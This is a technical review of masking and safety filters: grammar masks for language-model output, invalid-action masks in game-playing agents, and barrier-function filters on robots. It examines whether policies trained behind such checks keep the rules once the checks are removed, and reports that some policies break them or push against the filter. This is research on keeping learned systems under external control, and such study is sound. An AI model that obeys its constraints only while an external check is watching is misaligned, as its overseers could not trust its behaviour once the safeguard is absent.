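*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by giving six open models the same prompts with and without a mask. The models solved 61.5% of mathematics, science and logic problems when they could answer freely, 57.3% when asked for a format, and 55.7% when the mask was added. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had helped develop grammar-aligned decoding, which corrects the distortion that masking causes, so they had no obvious reason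 to play down that distortion.

The loss was largely avoidable. When the models answered freely and put the answer into the required format in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

Other experiments disagree, perhaps because only some schemas leave room for reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models with a schema that allowed only the final answer. Enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in broken JSON that a program could not use, so the share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from about 12% to 11%. But wrong answers became harder to catch, because the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, used a schema with a reasoning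 field before the answer. On three reasoning tasks, no enforcement engine made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate, and the best one raised its accuracy by about three points on each.

Tool calls can gain much more from masking, because a malformed call always fails. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that masking raised the share of correct calls by Llama-3.2-3B from 33% to 78%, mainly by eliminating malformed ones. Masking doesn't improve correctness when a model already gets the format right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found no change in correctness for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were all valid without a mask. For Qwen3-8B, masking raised validity by 15.5 points and correctness by 5.5.

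A schema can also rule out the right answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if the grammar accepts only names from a list of tools, the model cannot decline to call one. A customer who asks the bank's assistant a legal question might then trigger a balance lookup. Because the fault is in the rule, better enforcement would only make the assistant follow it more reliably.

### What training adds to an enforced format

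If an engine handles a schema correctly, a mask enforces the output's form without any training. Training still affects what the model writes within that form. Lee and colleagues tested gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on mathematics problems with a mask for XML, another data format. It answered 29.5% correctly, while its predecessor answered 86.7% correctly with the same prompt and mask. The newer model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. It did well with a JSON mask, and with XML when there was no mask. Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars, although they could not inspect that training.

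*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, provides more direct evidence by keeping the grammar fixed and changing only the model. Llama models wrote several outputs for each input with the mask on. A frozen copy of the original model scored each output on how probable it was given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. The second score penalizes vague outputs that would suit almost any input. Reinforcement learning then made the better-scoring outputs more likely, without needing human-written answers.

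The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search uses more computation at inference to keep several partial outputs and extend the most probable ones.

| | Translation into sign-language notation | Topic classification | Finding names in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| Original model with beam search | 63.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
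| Trained model | 75.4 | 56.0 | 78.7 |

Training improved the score by an average of 9.8 points across three model sizes and all three tasks. The mask was on in every row of the results, so these gains are in content rather than form. Beam search with the original model was still better at finding names, which shows that extra computation can sometimes replace training. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once. A new grammar would also require training again, whereas a masking engine only has to compile the new schema.

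Training a model to produce valid output is still useful when a developer cannot use a mask or the engine rejects the schema. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used validity as a training signal and reports an improvement of up to 16% in generating correct JSON for complex schemas. A working mask would make that improvement in validity redundant, but if the model already tends to write valid JSON, the mask has less to correct and fewer chances to distort the content.

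## Game agents trained with invalid moves masked out

Tuccio and colleagues kept the grammar mask on during both training and testing, so their results cannot show what the models would write without it. Experiments with game-playing agents come closer to answering this. At any moment most moves in a strategy game are invalid, and developers often mask them out from the first step of training, a practice called invalid action masking. In Dota 2, a team battle game, an agent chooses from 1,837,080 possible actions, including purchases it cannot afford. A game's rules determine which moves are valid, so the verifier is usually exact.

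### Removing the mask after training

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón ran a simple test with the filter turned off in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Their agents earned one point when a worker picked up a resource and another when the resource reached the base. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

For each action, an agent filled in eight fields, including the unit to command, the type of action, the direction and the unit to attack. It chose the unit to command by naming a square on the map. Huang and Ontañón masked only the unit to command and the unit to attack, so agents could still make other mistakes, such as choosing a bad direction. An agent usually had just two units to command, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest.

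The table gives averages over four training runs. A wrong pick is a step where the agent chose a square that had no unit it could command.

| | 4 × 4 map | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points per episode** | | | | |
| Trained with the mask, mask on | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Trained with the mask, mask removed | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action | 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
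| Trained with neither | 30.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Wrong picks per episode** | | | | |
| Trained with the mask, mask removed | 81 | 137 | 166 | 151 |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with neither | 5 | 193 | 187 | 199 |

When the mask was removed, agents trained with it picked the wrong unit on a large share of their steps. Between 64 and 165 of these picks per episode were invalid units, and the rest were units the agents did not own. The agents had still learned the task, since on the 16 × 16 map they earned 17.3 points in the roughly 34 steps per episode that remained.

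The agents trained with neither a mask nor a penalty can serve as the base model, because they learned from the task alone. On the three larger maps, the masked agents retained 29%, 12% and 24% of the reduction in wrong picks. On the smallest map the retained share was negative, because the masked agents made about 16 times as many wrong picks as the base agents. That map was small enough for the base agents to find rewards by themselves. They presumably learned to avoid wrong picks because each one wasted a step, which the masked agents never experienced in training.

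Penalised agents learned the rule, but they were useful only on the smallest map. There, a penalty of 0.01 produced a perfect score with almost no wrong picks and no mask at any stage. When Huang and Ontañón raised the penalty to 1, the agents made no wrong picks but scored nothing, which looks like avoidance. On the larger maps, no penalty setting produced more than one point per episode. Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask do much better than penalised ones even after the mask is removed. This is true of points on the larger maps, but the penalised agents followed the rule far better.

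### Why the agent never learns to rank the forbidden move low

Huang and Ontañón explain the update with a four-action example. A network gives each action a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If all four scores are 1, each action has a probability of 25%. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero and the other three rise to 33% each.

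The agent tries the first action and receives a reward of 1. Training then changes the scores in the direction that makes the first action more likely:

| Change to the score | First | Second | Third (forbidden) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Without the mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With the mask on, a forbidden action's score before masking has no effect on the agent's actions or reward. The gradient for that score is therefore zero, so there is no training signal to lower it.

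If we apply each update once at full size and then remove the mask, the agent trained with the mask gives the forbidden action a probability of 23% and each of the two permitted actions it didn't try 16%. The agent trained without a mask gives all three 17%. Masked training therefore made the forbidden action slightly less likely relative to the rewarded action, but left it more likely than two valid ones. This fits the results on the largest map, where the masked agents picked a valid unit on about a quarter of their steps, which is far more often than chance but far too rarely to count as compliance.

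In a real network, all the scores depend on shared parameters, so a forbidden action's score can also drift as the agent learns about other situations. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (Kristensen and Burelli, 2020) reports an extreme case in Lily's Garden, a game in which players click on groups of matching pieces. After about 1.5 million training steps, the masked agent's underlying policy gave an invalid move a probability of 100%. The mask removed that move, no remaining move had any probability, and training broke down. A later version, tested without the mask, was worse than random at finding valid moves. Because its training broke down, this agent is a poor guide to how masked agents normally behave, but it shows how far the probabilities of masked moves can drift.

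Kristensen and Burelli had more success when they gave the agent the map of valid moves as an extra input and let it choose any move. This agent reached its highest reward after 0.5 million steps, compared with 4 million for a similar agent without the map, and completed more levels than any other version. It still needed a verifier to supply the map at every step.

### Updating the unmasked probabilities

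A simple change to the training method does lower the scores of forbidden moves. The agent still chooses from the masked probabilities, but the update uses the unmasked ones, as in the second row of the table of score changes. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. With the mask on, the agent earned 59.6, 40, 40 and 38.5 points on the four maps. It exceeded 40 on the smallest map because it learned to cross the map for extra resources. On the largest map, naive masking took 49% of the training run to solve the task, while ordinary masking took 18%. Its updates also changed the policy much more abruptly, which Huang and Ontañón warn could hurt performance on harder tasks. They did not report how the agent performed with the mask removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it learned the rule.

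Part of the instability comes from a mismatch between the masked and unmasked probabilities. Let μ be the share of the unmasked probability that falls on valid moves. The mask divides each valid move's probability by μ, so the ratio of unmasked to masked probability is always μ. In the four-action example, μ is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.25/0.33. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (2026), which trains agents to route traffic through optical networks, identifies a falling μ as a cause of unstable training. It adds −log μ to the training loss, which penalises the agent for putting probability on invalid moves even though the mask would block them.

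*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) uses a similar penalty, λ(1 − μ), for agents that assign factory jobs to machines. The two penalties differ most when the agent strongly prefers invalid moves. If an invalid move has probability π, the first penalty pushes its score down in proportion to π and the second in proportion to λπμ. At μ = 0.01, the second push is only a hundredth as strong as the first unless a larger λ compensates.

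Lassoued and colleagues apply this penalty only to the permanent scheduling rules, such as the order of operations in a job. They handle machine breakdowns with an ordinary mask, because a breakdown is an outside event and the agent gains nothing from learning to predict the mask. They expect the penalty to make the agent rely less on a mask for the permanent rules. But the agent still chose from a list of valid moves when they compared it with standard scheduling methods, so that comparison does not show that it can do without a mask.

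### Training without a mask can suppress valid moves

If masked training does not teach the rule, a developer could leave out the mask and let the agent learn from its mistakes. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this approach, which it calls valid action suppression. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training keeps lowering its score. Because the network uses the same parameters for every location, the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. When the agent gets there, it almost never tries the one action it needs.

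They prove a bound for a simplified network in which each score is a linear function of fixed features. The invalid action must be worse than the best valid one everywhere the agent has been, and the features of the new location must overlap with those of the places it has visited. If the agent starts with n equally likely actions, the probability of the suppressed action at the new location is then at most

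e^(−K) / n

where K is the total amount by which training has lowered the action's score there. This makes the decline exponential in K, but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each update is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited places, so K grows more slowly as the action becomes rare.

Developers often reward an agent for keeping its choices varied, which is called entropy regularisation. In the same analysis, this guarantees a minimum probability of

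exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where r_max is the largest possible reward, β is the strength of the bonus and γ is the discount on future rewards. The guarantee can be very weak. With the settings for the largest network in the experiments, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, the minimum is e^(−500,000) even if r_max is only 1.

The main experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Typically, only five to eight are valid at any time. An invalid action does nothing and carries no penalty. To descend a floor, the agent must stand on a ladder after killing at least eight monsters. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing to descend when it could fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million steps. It stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million steps before recovering. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 50% and 100%.

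Suppression delayed learning in Craftax but did not prevent it. After a billion steps, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. Huang and Ontañón trained for only 500,000 steps, so some of their unmasked agents may not have had time to recover.

### Replacing the game's mask with a learned one

Zabounidis and colleagues propose keeping the mask during training and adding a second task, feasibility classification, in which a small additional output predicts whether each action is valid in the current state. The game's rules supply the correct labels. Learning to predict them forces the network to distinguish a staircase from a corridor, which ordinary masked training does not require.

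Some prediction errors matter more than others. Wrongly blocking a move that the agent would never choose does no harm, while wrongly blocking its preferred move can ruin the plan. The training loss therefore gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's choices. After training, the predictions can replace the game's mask. The table gives average Craftax scores over four training runs:

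| Network | No mask in training | Mask only, tested with the true mask | Mask and predictor, tested with the true mask | Mask and predictor, tested with the learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Largest (hybrid) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The weighting mattered. With a standard loss that did not take into account the agent's preferences, the largest network's score fell from 45.0 with the true mask to 21.2 with the learned one.

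This remedy lets the developer drop the game's validity check, but a learned mask still filters the agent's moves. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test the agent without a mask, so their result does not show that it internalised which moves are valid. The learned mask was about 99% accurate, which means roughly one wrong label every two or three steps, since it labels 43 actions at each step.

The paper reports that agents trained with the mask alone fell to a score of −0.9 when the true mask was unavailable. That test replaced the true mask with a predicted one, and these agents had no trained predictor, so the score may be weak evidence of how the policy would act without any mask. The probabilities inside the network are better evidence. Early in training, the mask-only agent gave "descend" a probability of about 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid, while an untrained agent would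 have given it 2.3%. The mask had let the agent learn that descending was valuable without learning when it was possible.

For a developer who cannot run the true mask after training, the learned mask offered no clear advantage in final score over training without a mask. The largest network scored 43.2 with the learned mask and 43.9 after unmasked training. The paper's text describes the 43.9 as measured with the true mask, but its table gives the same figure under both kinds of mask, which suggests that neither was used. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the predictor without masking the agent's moves. When tested with learned masks, this agent did as well as the one trained with the true mask.

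## Robots trained behind a safety filter that is then removed

A robot's safety filter usually corrects an unsafe action, whereas a game's mask can only allow a move or block it. Developers often run the filter during training to prevent crashes. In several experiments, researchers then switched it off to see how the policy behaved by itself.

### How a control barrier function corrects a robot

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, h. It is positive when the robot is in a safe state, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a round robot near a round obstacle, h can simply be the gap between them. The filter then enforces one condition on how fast h may fall:

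rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. If α is 1 per second, a robot may approach an obstacle at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 0.4 m away, and at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. Because the permitted speed shrinks with the gap, the gap never reaches zero.

The condition assumes continuous time, while a simulator moves in small steps. For a robot whose velocity the policy controls directly, Yang and colleagues prove that the condition still holds up to an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. This lets them calculate each correction with a short formula instead of running an optimisation program at every training step. Let v be the velocity that the policy proposes, a the direction in which h rises fastest (the gradient of h) and b = −αh. If a·v is at least b, the filter leaves v alone. Otherwise it uses

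v_safe = v + (b − a·v) · a / ‖a‖²

Suppose the robot and the obstacle each have a radius of 0.3 m and their centres are 1 m apart, so the gap h is 0.4 m. The obstacle is straight ahead, and α is again 1 per second. The policy proposes a velocity of (1, 0.5), meaning 1 m/s forward and 0.5 m/s left. The gap grows fastest if the robot backs straight away, so a = (−1, 0). Then a·v = −1 and b = −0.4, so the proposal would close the gap 0.6 m/s too fast. The filter subtracts 0.6 m/s from the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot moves at (0.4, 0.5).

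The smallest correction can leave the robot stuck. If the policy proposes (1, 0), straight at the obstacle, the filter reduces the forward speed but never adds sideways movement, so the robot creeps towards the obstacle and stops in front of it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops, among the side effects of barrier filters in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Noisy sensors are another problem, because the filter needs to know where the robot and the obstacle are. Both problems are reasons to want a policy that can do without the filter.

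### Penalising proposals that the filter had to change

In the example, the filter turns every proposal with a forward speed above 0.4 m/s and a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s into the same movement. A policy that proposes 1 m/s forward gets the same task reward as one that proposes 0.4 m/s, so training does not favor the safe proposal. Similarly, the scores of the masked moves in games received no training signal.

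Training might even favour the unsafe proposal. Reinforcement learning usually adds random variation to a policy's actions to discover better ones. With this variation, a policy that aims for 0.4 m/s will sometimes move more slowly than the filter allows, while one that aims for 1 m/s will nearly always move at exactly the permitted speed.

CBF-RL, the method that Yang and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2025, adds a reward that depends on the proposal rather than the corrected movement:

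r = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

The first term penalises the policy by how much its proposed action violates the barrier condition. The second penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions, up to a maximum of 1, at a rate set by σ. Both terms are zero when the filter has nothing to correct.

The navigation experiment sets σ to 0.5 and gives the reward a weight of 100. The proposal of (1, 0.5) would then score −0.6 on the first term and −0.76 on the second, for a penalty of about 136 points. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, a collision loses 1, and a full-speed step towards the goal earns 20. A policy that proposed (0.4, 0.5) directly would make the same movement without a penalty.

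### What the navigation policies retained

The navigation task took place in a simulated square room. A round robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and its starting point, the goal and the obstacles changed each time. Yang and colleagues trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often each one succeeded:

| Training | Runtime filter off | Runtime filter on |
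|---|---|---|
| Task only | 51.4% | not tested |
| Added reward | 91.9% | not tested |
| Filter | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Filter and added reward | 92.7% | 99.0% |

With the filter on, the two policies trained behind it performed almost equally well. When it was switched off, performance fell by about 6 percentage points for the policy trained with both parts and by about 60 for the one trained with the filter alone.

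Yang and colleagues do not calculate retained shares, but we can do so if we count every failure as a violation and use the task-only policy as the base model. The policy trained with both parts retained (48.6 − 7.3) / (48.6 − 1.0), or about 87%, of the reduction in failures. The policy trained with the filter alone had a retained share of (48.6 − 61.3) / (48.6 − 1.2), or about −27%, because it failed more often than the task-only policy. A policy that had learned to push against the filter would produce this result, but they did not test that explanation.

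These success rates measure compliance only roughly, because success means reaching the goal. The policies had a time limit, so a robot that got stuck could fail without touching anything. A robot could also reach the goal after approaching an obstacle faster than the barrier condition allows. Counting collisions and breaches of the barrier condition would distinguish these cases.

Yang and colleagues never tested the task-only policy with a filter, so we don't know whether a filter would have been enough without training for compliance. The filter might have prevented nearly every collision or left many robots stuck.

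The added reward also accounts for nearly all of the improvement with the filter off. The policy trained with the reward alone succeeded only 0.8 points less often than the one trained with both the reward and the filter, a difference that could easily be chance. Training behind the filter did help policies learn faster and avoid violations during training. The gap in success also widened to about 4 points when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% with both, 87.6% with the reward alone).

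Without the filter, even the best policy failed in 7.3% of environments, compared with 1.0% with it. Yang and colleagues describe their method as enabling safe deployment without a runtime filter, but whether a 7.3% failure rate is safe enough depends on what the robot might hit.

### Trials on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. In the first task, the robot received commands that would have taken it into an obstacle. It located the obstacle with a depth camera, and the barrier function measured the distance between them. The robot changed its speed and direction to avoid a collision.

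The second task was climbing stairs. For this task, h was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the riser of the next stair, so that the policy would learn not to stub the robot's toes. The robot could not see the stairs and had to estimate their height and depth from its own joints and movements. It climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and concrete stairs outdoors. On stairs 30 cm high, it went up and down successfully, but with a policy trained without the filter and added reward, it caught its feet and stumbled.

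These trials show that a policy trained this way can work on a real robot without a filter, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues report no number of attempts or success rate. They also did not run the same policies with a filter on the robot. The stair training changed the rewards for foot height and foot force too, so the barrier may not explain the whole improvement. Each barrier function covers only one hazard, so a robot could satisfy it and still fall over.

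### Earlier evidence that agents come to depend on the filter

Yang and colleagues report one success rate per method, but not how much it varied between training runs. An older and much larger experiment found that this variation matters. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning method, filter and training set-up. (Run-time assurance is another name for a safety filter.) They tested every agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

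Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that the comparisons were often unfair. In some, the agents trained with a safety method started from easier positions than the ordinary agents. When the researchers removed such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

The main task was spacecraft docking, in two and three dimensions. An agent had to bring a small craft to within 20 m of another and arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The rule was a speed limit that fell from about 0.41 m/s at a distance of 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

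Two of the filters switched to a backup controller when the craft was about to leave the safe region. The other two used barrier conditions to make the smallest possible correction. Each type had an explicit version, which used a safe region defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulated a backup manoeuvre to check that the craft would stay safe.

The table shows how many steps per episode the agents spent breaking the rule once the filter was off. It covers four of the five training set-ups and agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method.

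| Task and filter | Task only | Penalty for violations, no filter | Filter only | Filter and penalty for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, backup, explicit | 132 | 1.1 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 2D, backup, implicit | 144 | 1.0 | 148 | 148 |
| 2D, barrier, explicit | 126 | 1.2 | 127 | 153 |
| 2D, barrier, implicit | 144 | 1.0 | 115 | 156 |
| 3D, backup, explicit | 154 | 0.9 | 134 | 1.0 |
| 3D, backup, implicit | 149 | 0.9 | 152 | 1.2 |
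| 3D, barrier, explicit | 175 | 1.3 | 133 | 6.0 |
| 3D, barrier, implicit | 135 | 1.3 | 90 | 78 |

Agents trained behind a filter without a penalty learned almost nothing about the speed limit. Violation counts understate the problem for some of them because their episodes ended sooner. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained behind a barrier filter broke the limit on over 90% of their steps once it was removed, compared with about 40% for agents trained on the task alone. Their docking success rate fell from 96% with the filter on to 23% (explicit filter) and 19% (implicit filter) without it.

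Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its reward and success rate drop significantly without the filter. This test can miss agents that succeed by breaking the rule the filter enforces. In the first row of the table, the agents trained with only a filter docked in 85% of attempts with it on and 83% with it off, so they do not look dependent. But without the filter, they exceeded the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps per episode.

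Adding a penalty for interventions had mixed results. It worked as well as penalising violations directly in three of the eight rows, and came close in a fourth. It largely failed in the other four, although in the last row the filter itself was at fault, since it intervened on practically every step and very few agents docked with it on. Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter.

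The size of the penalties may explain part of this. An agent lost 0.001 points for each intervention and at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, and it earned 1 point for docking. Behind the explicit barrier filter in two dimensions, agents with the intervention penalty triggered the filter about 199 times per episode and lost only 0.2 points in total for doing so. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

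In the fifth training set-up, the agents learned from the filter's corrected actions as if they had chosen those actions themselves. With PPO, these agents almost never docked, with or without the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* points out that methods like PPO have to learn from the action the policy proposed. PPO's updates assume that the policy chose the recorded action, which is false when the filter chose it.

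The dependence on the filter also disappeared when the rule matched the task. In a third environment, the task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the rule was not to let it tilt more than 1 radian. PPO agents trained on the task alone never broke this rule, and those trained behind a filter did not need the filter either, except when they learned from corrected actions.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a filter and penalising safety violations produced the best agents overall. If training has to be safe, for instance because it takes place on real hardware, they recommend using a filter and penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

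### How strong the penalty has to be

*Safety Filtering While Training* varied the penalty that Hamilton and colleagues had kept fixed. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight, and a filter predicted its path over the next 20 steps and corrected any command that would lead to a violation. The reward fell by a weight multiplied by the squared size of each correction. The table gives average scores for following the path, out of a maximum of 250:

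| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the best score with the filter on, but that policy could hardly fly without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the score with the filter on by about 3 points. Switching the filter off then no longer reduced the average score, although the unfiltered scores varied much more. A developer who tuned the penalty only with the filter running would have chosen one of the policies most dependent on the filter.

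The scores measure how well the drone followed the path, not violations. Without the filter, every policy broke the limits, even those trained with the heaviest penalties, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. The task encouraged violations because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the limits. This also explains why the policy trained without a filter scored higher when run without one.

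### Correcting a policy that learns by imitation

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert, so a developer can use the filter to create better examples. Cao and Borrelli tested this with a simulated racing car. The expert was a controller that planned its route ahead. Violations, such as leaving the track, occurred in 31 of its 120 episodes without a filter and in none with one.

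The obvious approach is to train the network on the filtered expert's actions, much as a developer might train a language model on repaired outputs. This helped, but the network still committed violations in 6.7% of episodes when it drove without a filter. Ordinary imitation treats an error that takes the car off the track the same as an equally large error towards the middle, so a network that copies safe actions imperfectly can still be unsafe.

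Cao and Borrelli instead alternate two kinds of training step. The first moves the network towards the expert's action. The second takes the network's own current proposal, asks the filter for the closest safe action it can find, and moves the network towards that. If the proposal is already safe, it needs no correction. Each imitation step is followed by up to eight of these safety steps, with a new target every time. The results below are for networks driving without a filter:

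| Training | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a safety penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The alternating method was the safest and no slower than plain imitation. Keeping the same targets throughout each block of safety steps, instead of calculating new ones, raised the violation rate substantially, to 6.1%. Cao and Borrelli did not test the trained network with the filter on. If the filter had stopped all the network's violations, as it did the expert's, the network would have kept about 94% of the reduction in violations once the filter was removed.

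Much of the improvement came from the data the network collected. During training, the network did more and more of the driving itself, and the expert showed what it would have done in the situations that came up. A safer network encountered different situations and so received different examples. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the final data from one run that had used safety steps and one ordinary run. With data from the run that had used safety steps, 3.6% of episodes contained a violation, compared with 30.6% with data from the ordinary run.

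Their mathematical guarantees apply only to the states in the training data, and the racing task does not meet all the conditions of the proof. They still consider a runtime filter a sensible fallback. Filtering the expert removed all its violations and added only about 0.05 seconds per lap, so a car that can run the filter on board loses little speed by keeping it. If the filter stays on permanently, as in *Turning Safety into Competence*, the policy's dependence on it is a problem only if the filter fails.

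## Robots that keep the filter: the case against training for compliance

Several of the robot policies that failed without a filter did well with one. A developer who never plans to remove the filter could therefore skip training for compliance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports this choice with a proof that a policy trained behind a suitable filter, with no reward or penalty for safety, can in the long run do its task as well as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The proof requires the same filter to stay on after training.

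### The separation theorem

The rule is a set of failure states that the robot must never enter, such as touching a wall. The safe set contains every state from which the robot can avoid these failure states forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the safe set.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that executes a safe action whatever the policy proposes and never changes a proposal that is already safe. Because it allows every safe action, Oh and colleagues call such a filter "sufficiently permissive". The barrier filter in the navigation example would not qualify, because it limited a robot 0.4 m from an obstacle to 0.4 m/s. A robot that can change its velocity instantly could move at 3 m/s for a tenth of a second from there and still stop in time.

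With a perfect filter, the robot never leaves the safe set during training, however bad its proposed actions are. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, if it still explores enough. If the trained policy's return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any always-safe policy could achieve.

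The proof compares two equations for the value of a state, meaning the best return the robot can get from there. For policies that choose only safe actions, the value is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · average V(next state) ]

where r is the immediate reward and γ, which is below 1, is the discount on later rewards. In the filtered environment the policy may propose anything, but the robot executes the filter's output φ(s, a):

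V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · average V(next state) ]

The two maxima are equal. The filter executes only safe actions, so the second maximum can't be higher. The policy can propose any safe action and the filter will leave it unchanged, so the second maximum can't be lower either. Since γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best values are the same.

This reasoning doesn't constrain what the policy proposes. As in the navigation example, a safe proposal and an unsafe one can result in the same movement after filtering. If that movement is the best safe one, both proposals are optimal, but the unsafe one breaks the rule once the filter is off. An optimal policy can therefore have any retained share, including a negative one.

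### Testing the theorem where the answer is known

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a method that builds on this theorem, include a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A point moves along a line by choosing its acceleration, within a limit. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but it earns more the closer it gets to either of two targets 2 units away. They trained policies behind different filters, using only the task reward. The table shows the average return, where higher (less negative) is better, and how often the point stayed safe when that was possible:

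| | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible controller, calculated exactly | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained behind an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Policy trained behind FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Filter that ignores the acceleration limit, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Filter that ignores the acceleration limit, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, the policy came within 0.03 of the optimum without any training for compliance, as the theorem predicts. In the last two rows, the filter relied on a bad model, in which the point could change its velocity instantly. With a cautious setting it blocked useful movements, and with a loose one it let the point break the rule every time.

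For most robots, nobody can calculate the exact filter. Oh and colleagues note that the standard method does not scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions. Their simulated car had 40 or 72 sensor readings, so they trained a network to estimate which states are safe and a fallback policy to get the car out of danger. One version of the filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

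The filter that simulated each action allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than both comparison methods, which had no filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the comparison policies. However, the first filter used the simulator itself as its model, which a real car could not do. Oh and colleagues did not train a policy with both the same filter and a penalty for corrections, so their experiments cannot show whether a safety term would have helped.

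### When a penalty helps the robot learn its task

The theorem describes where learning ends up, but real training may stop far short of that. Suppose the best speed near a goal is 0.2 m/s, while the filter allows up to 0.4 m/s. If a policy proposes about 1 m/s, with small random variations, the filter always reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s, so the robot never tries the slower speeds that would be better.

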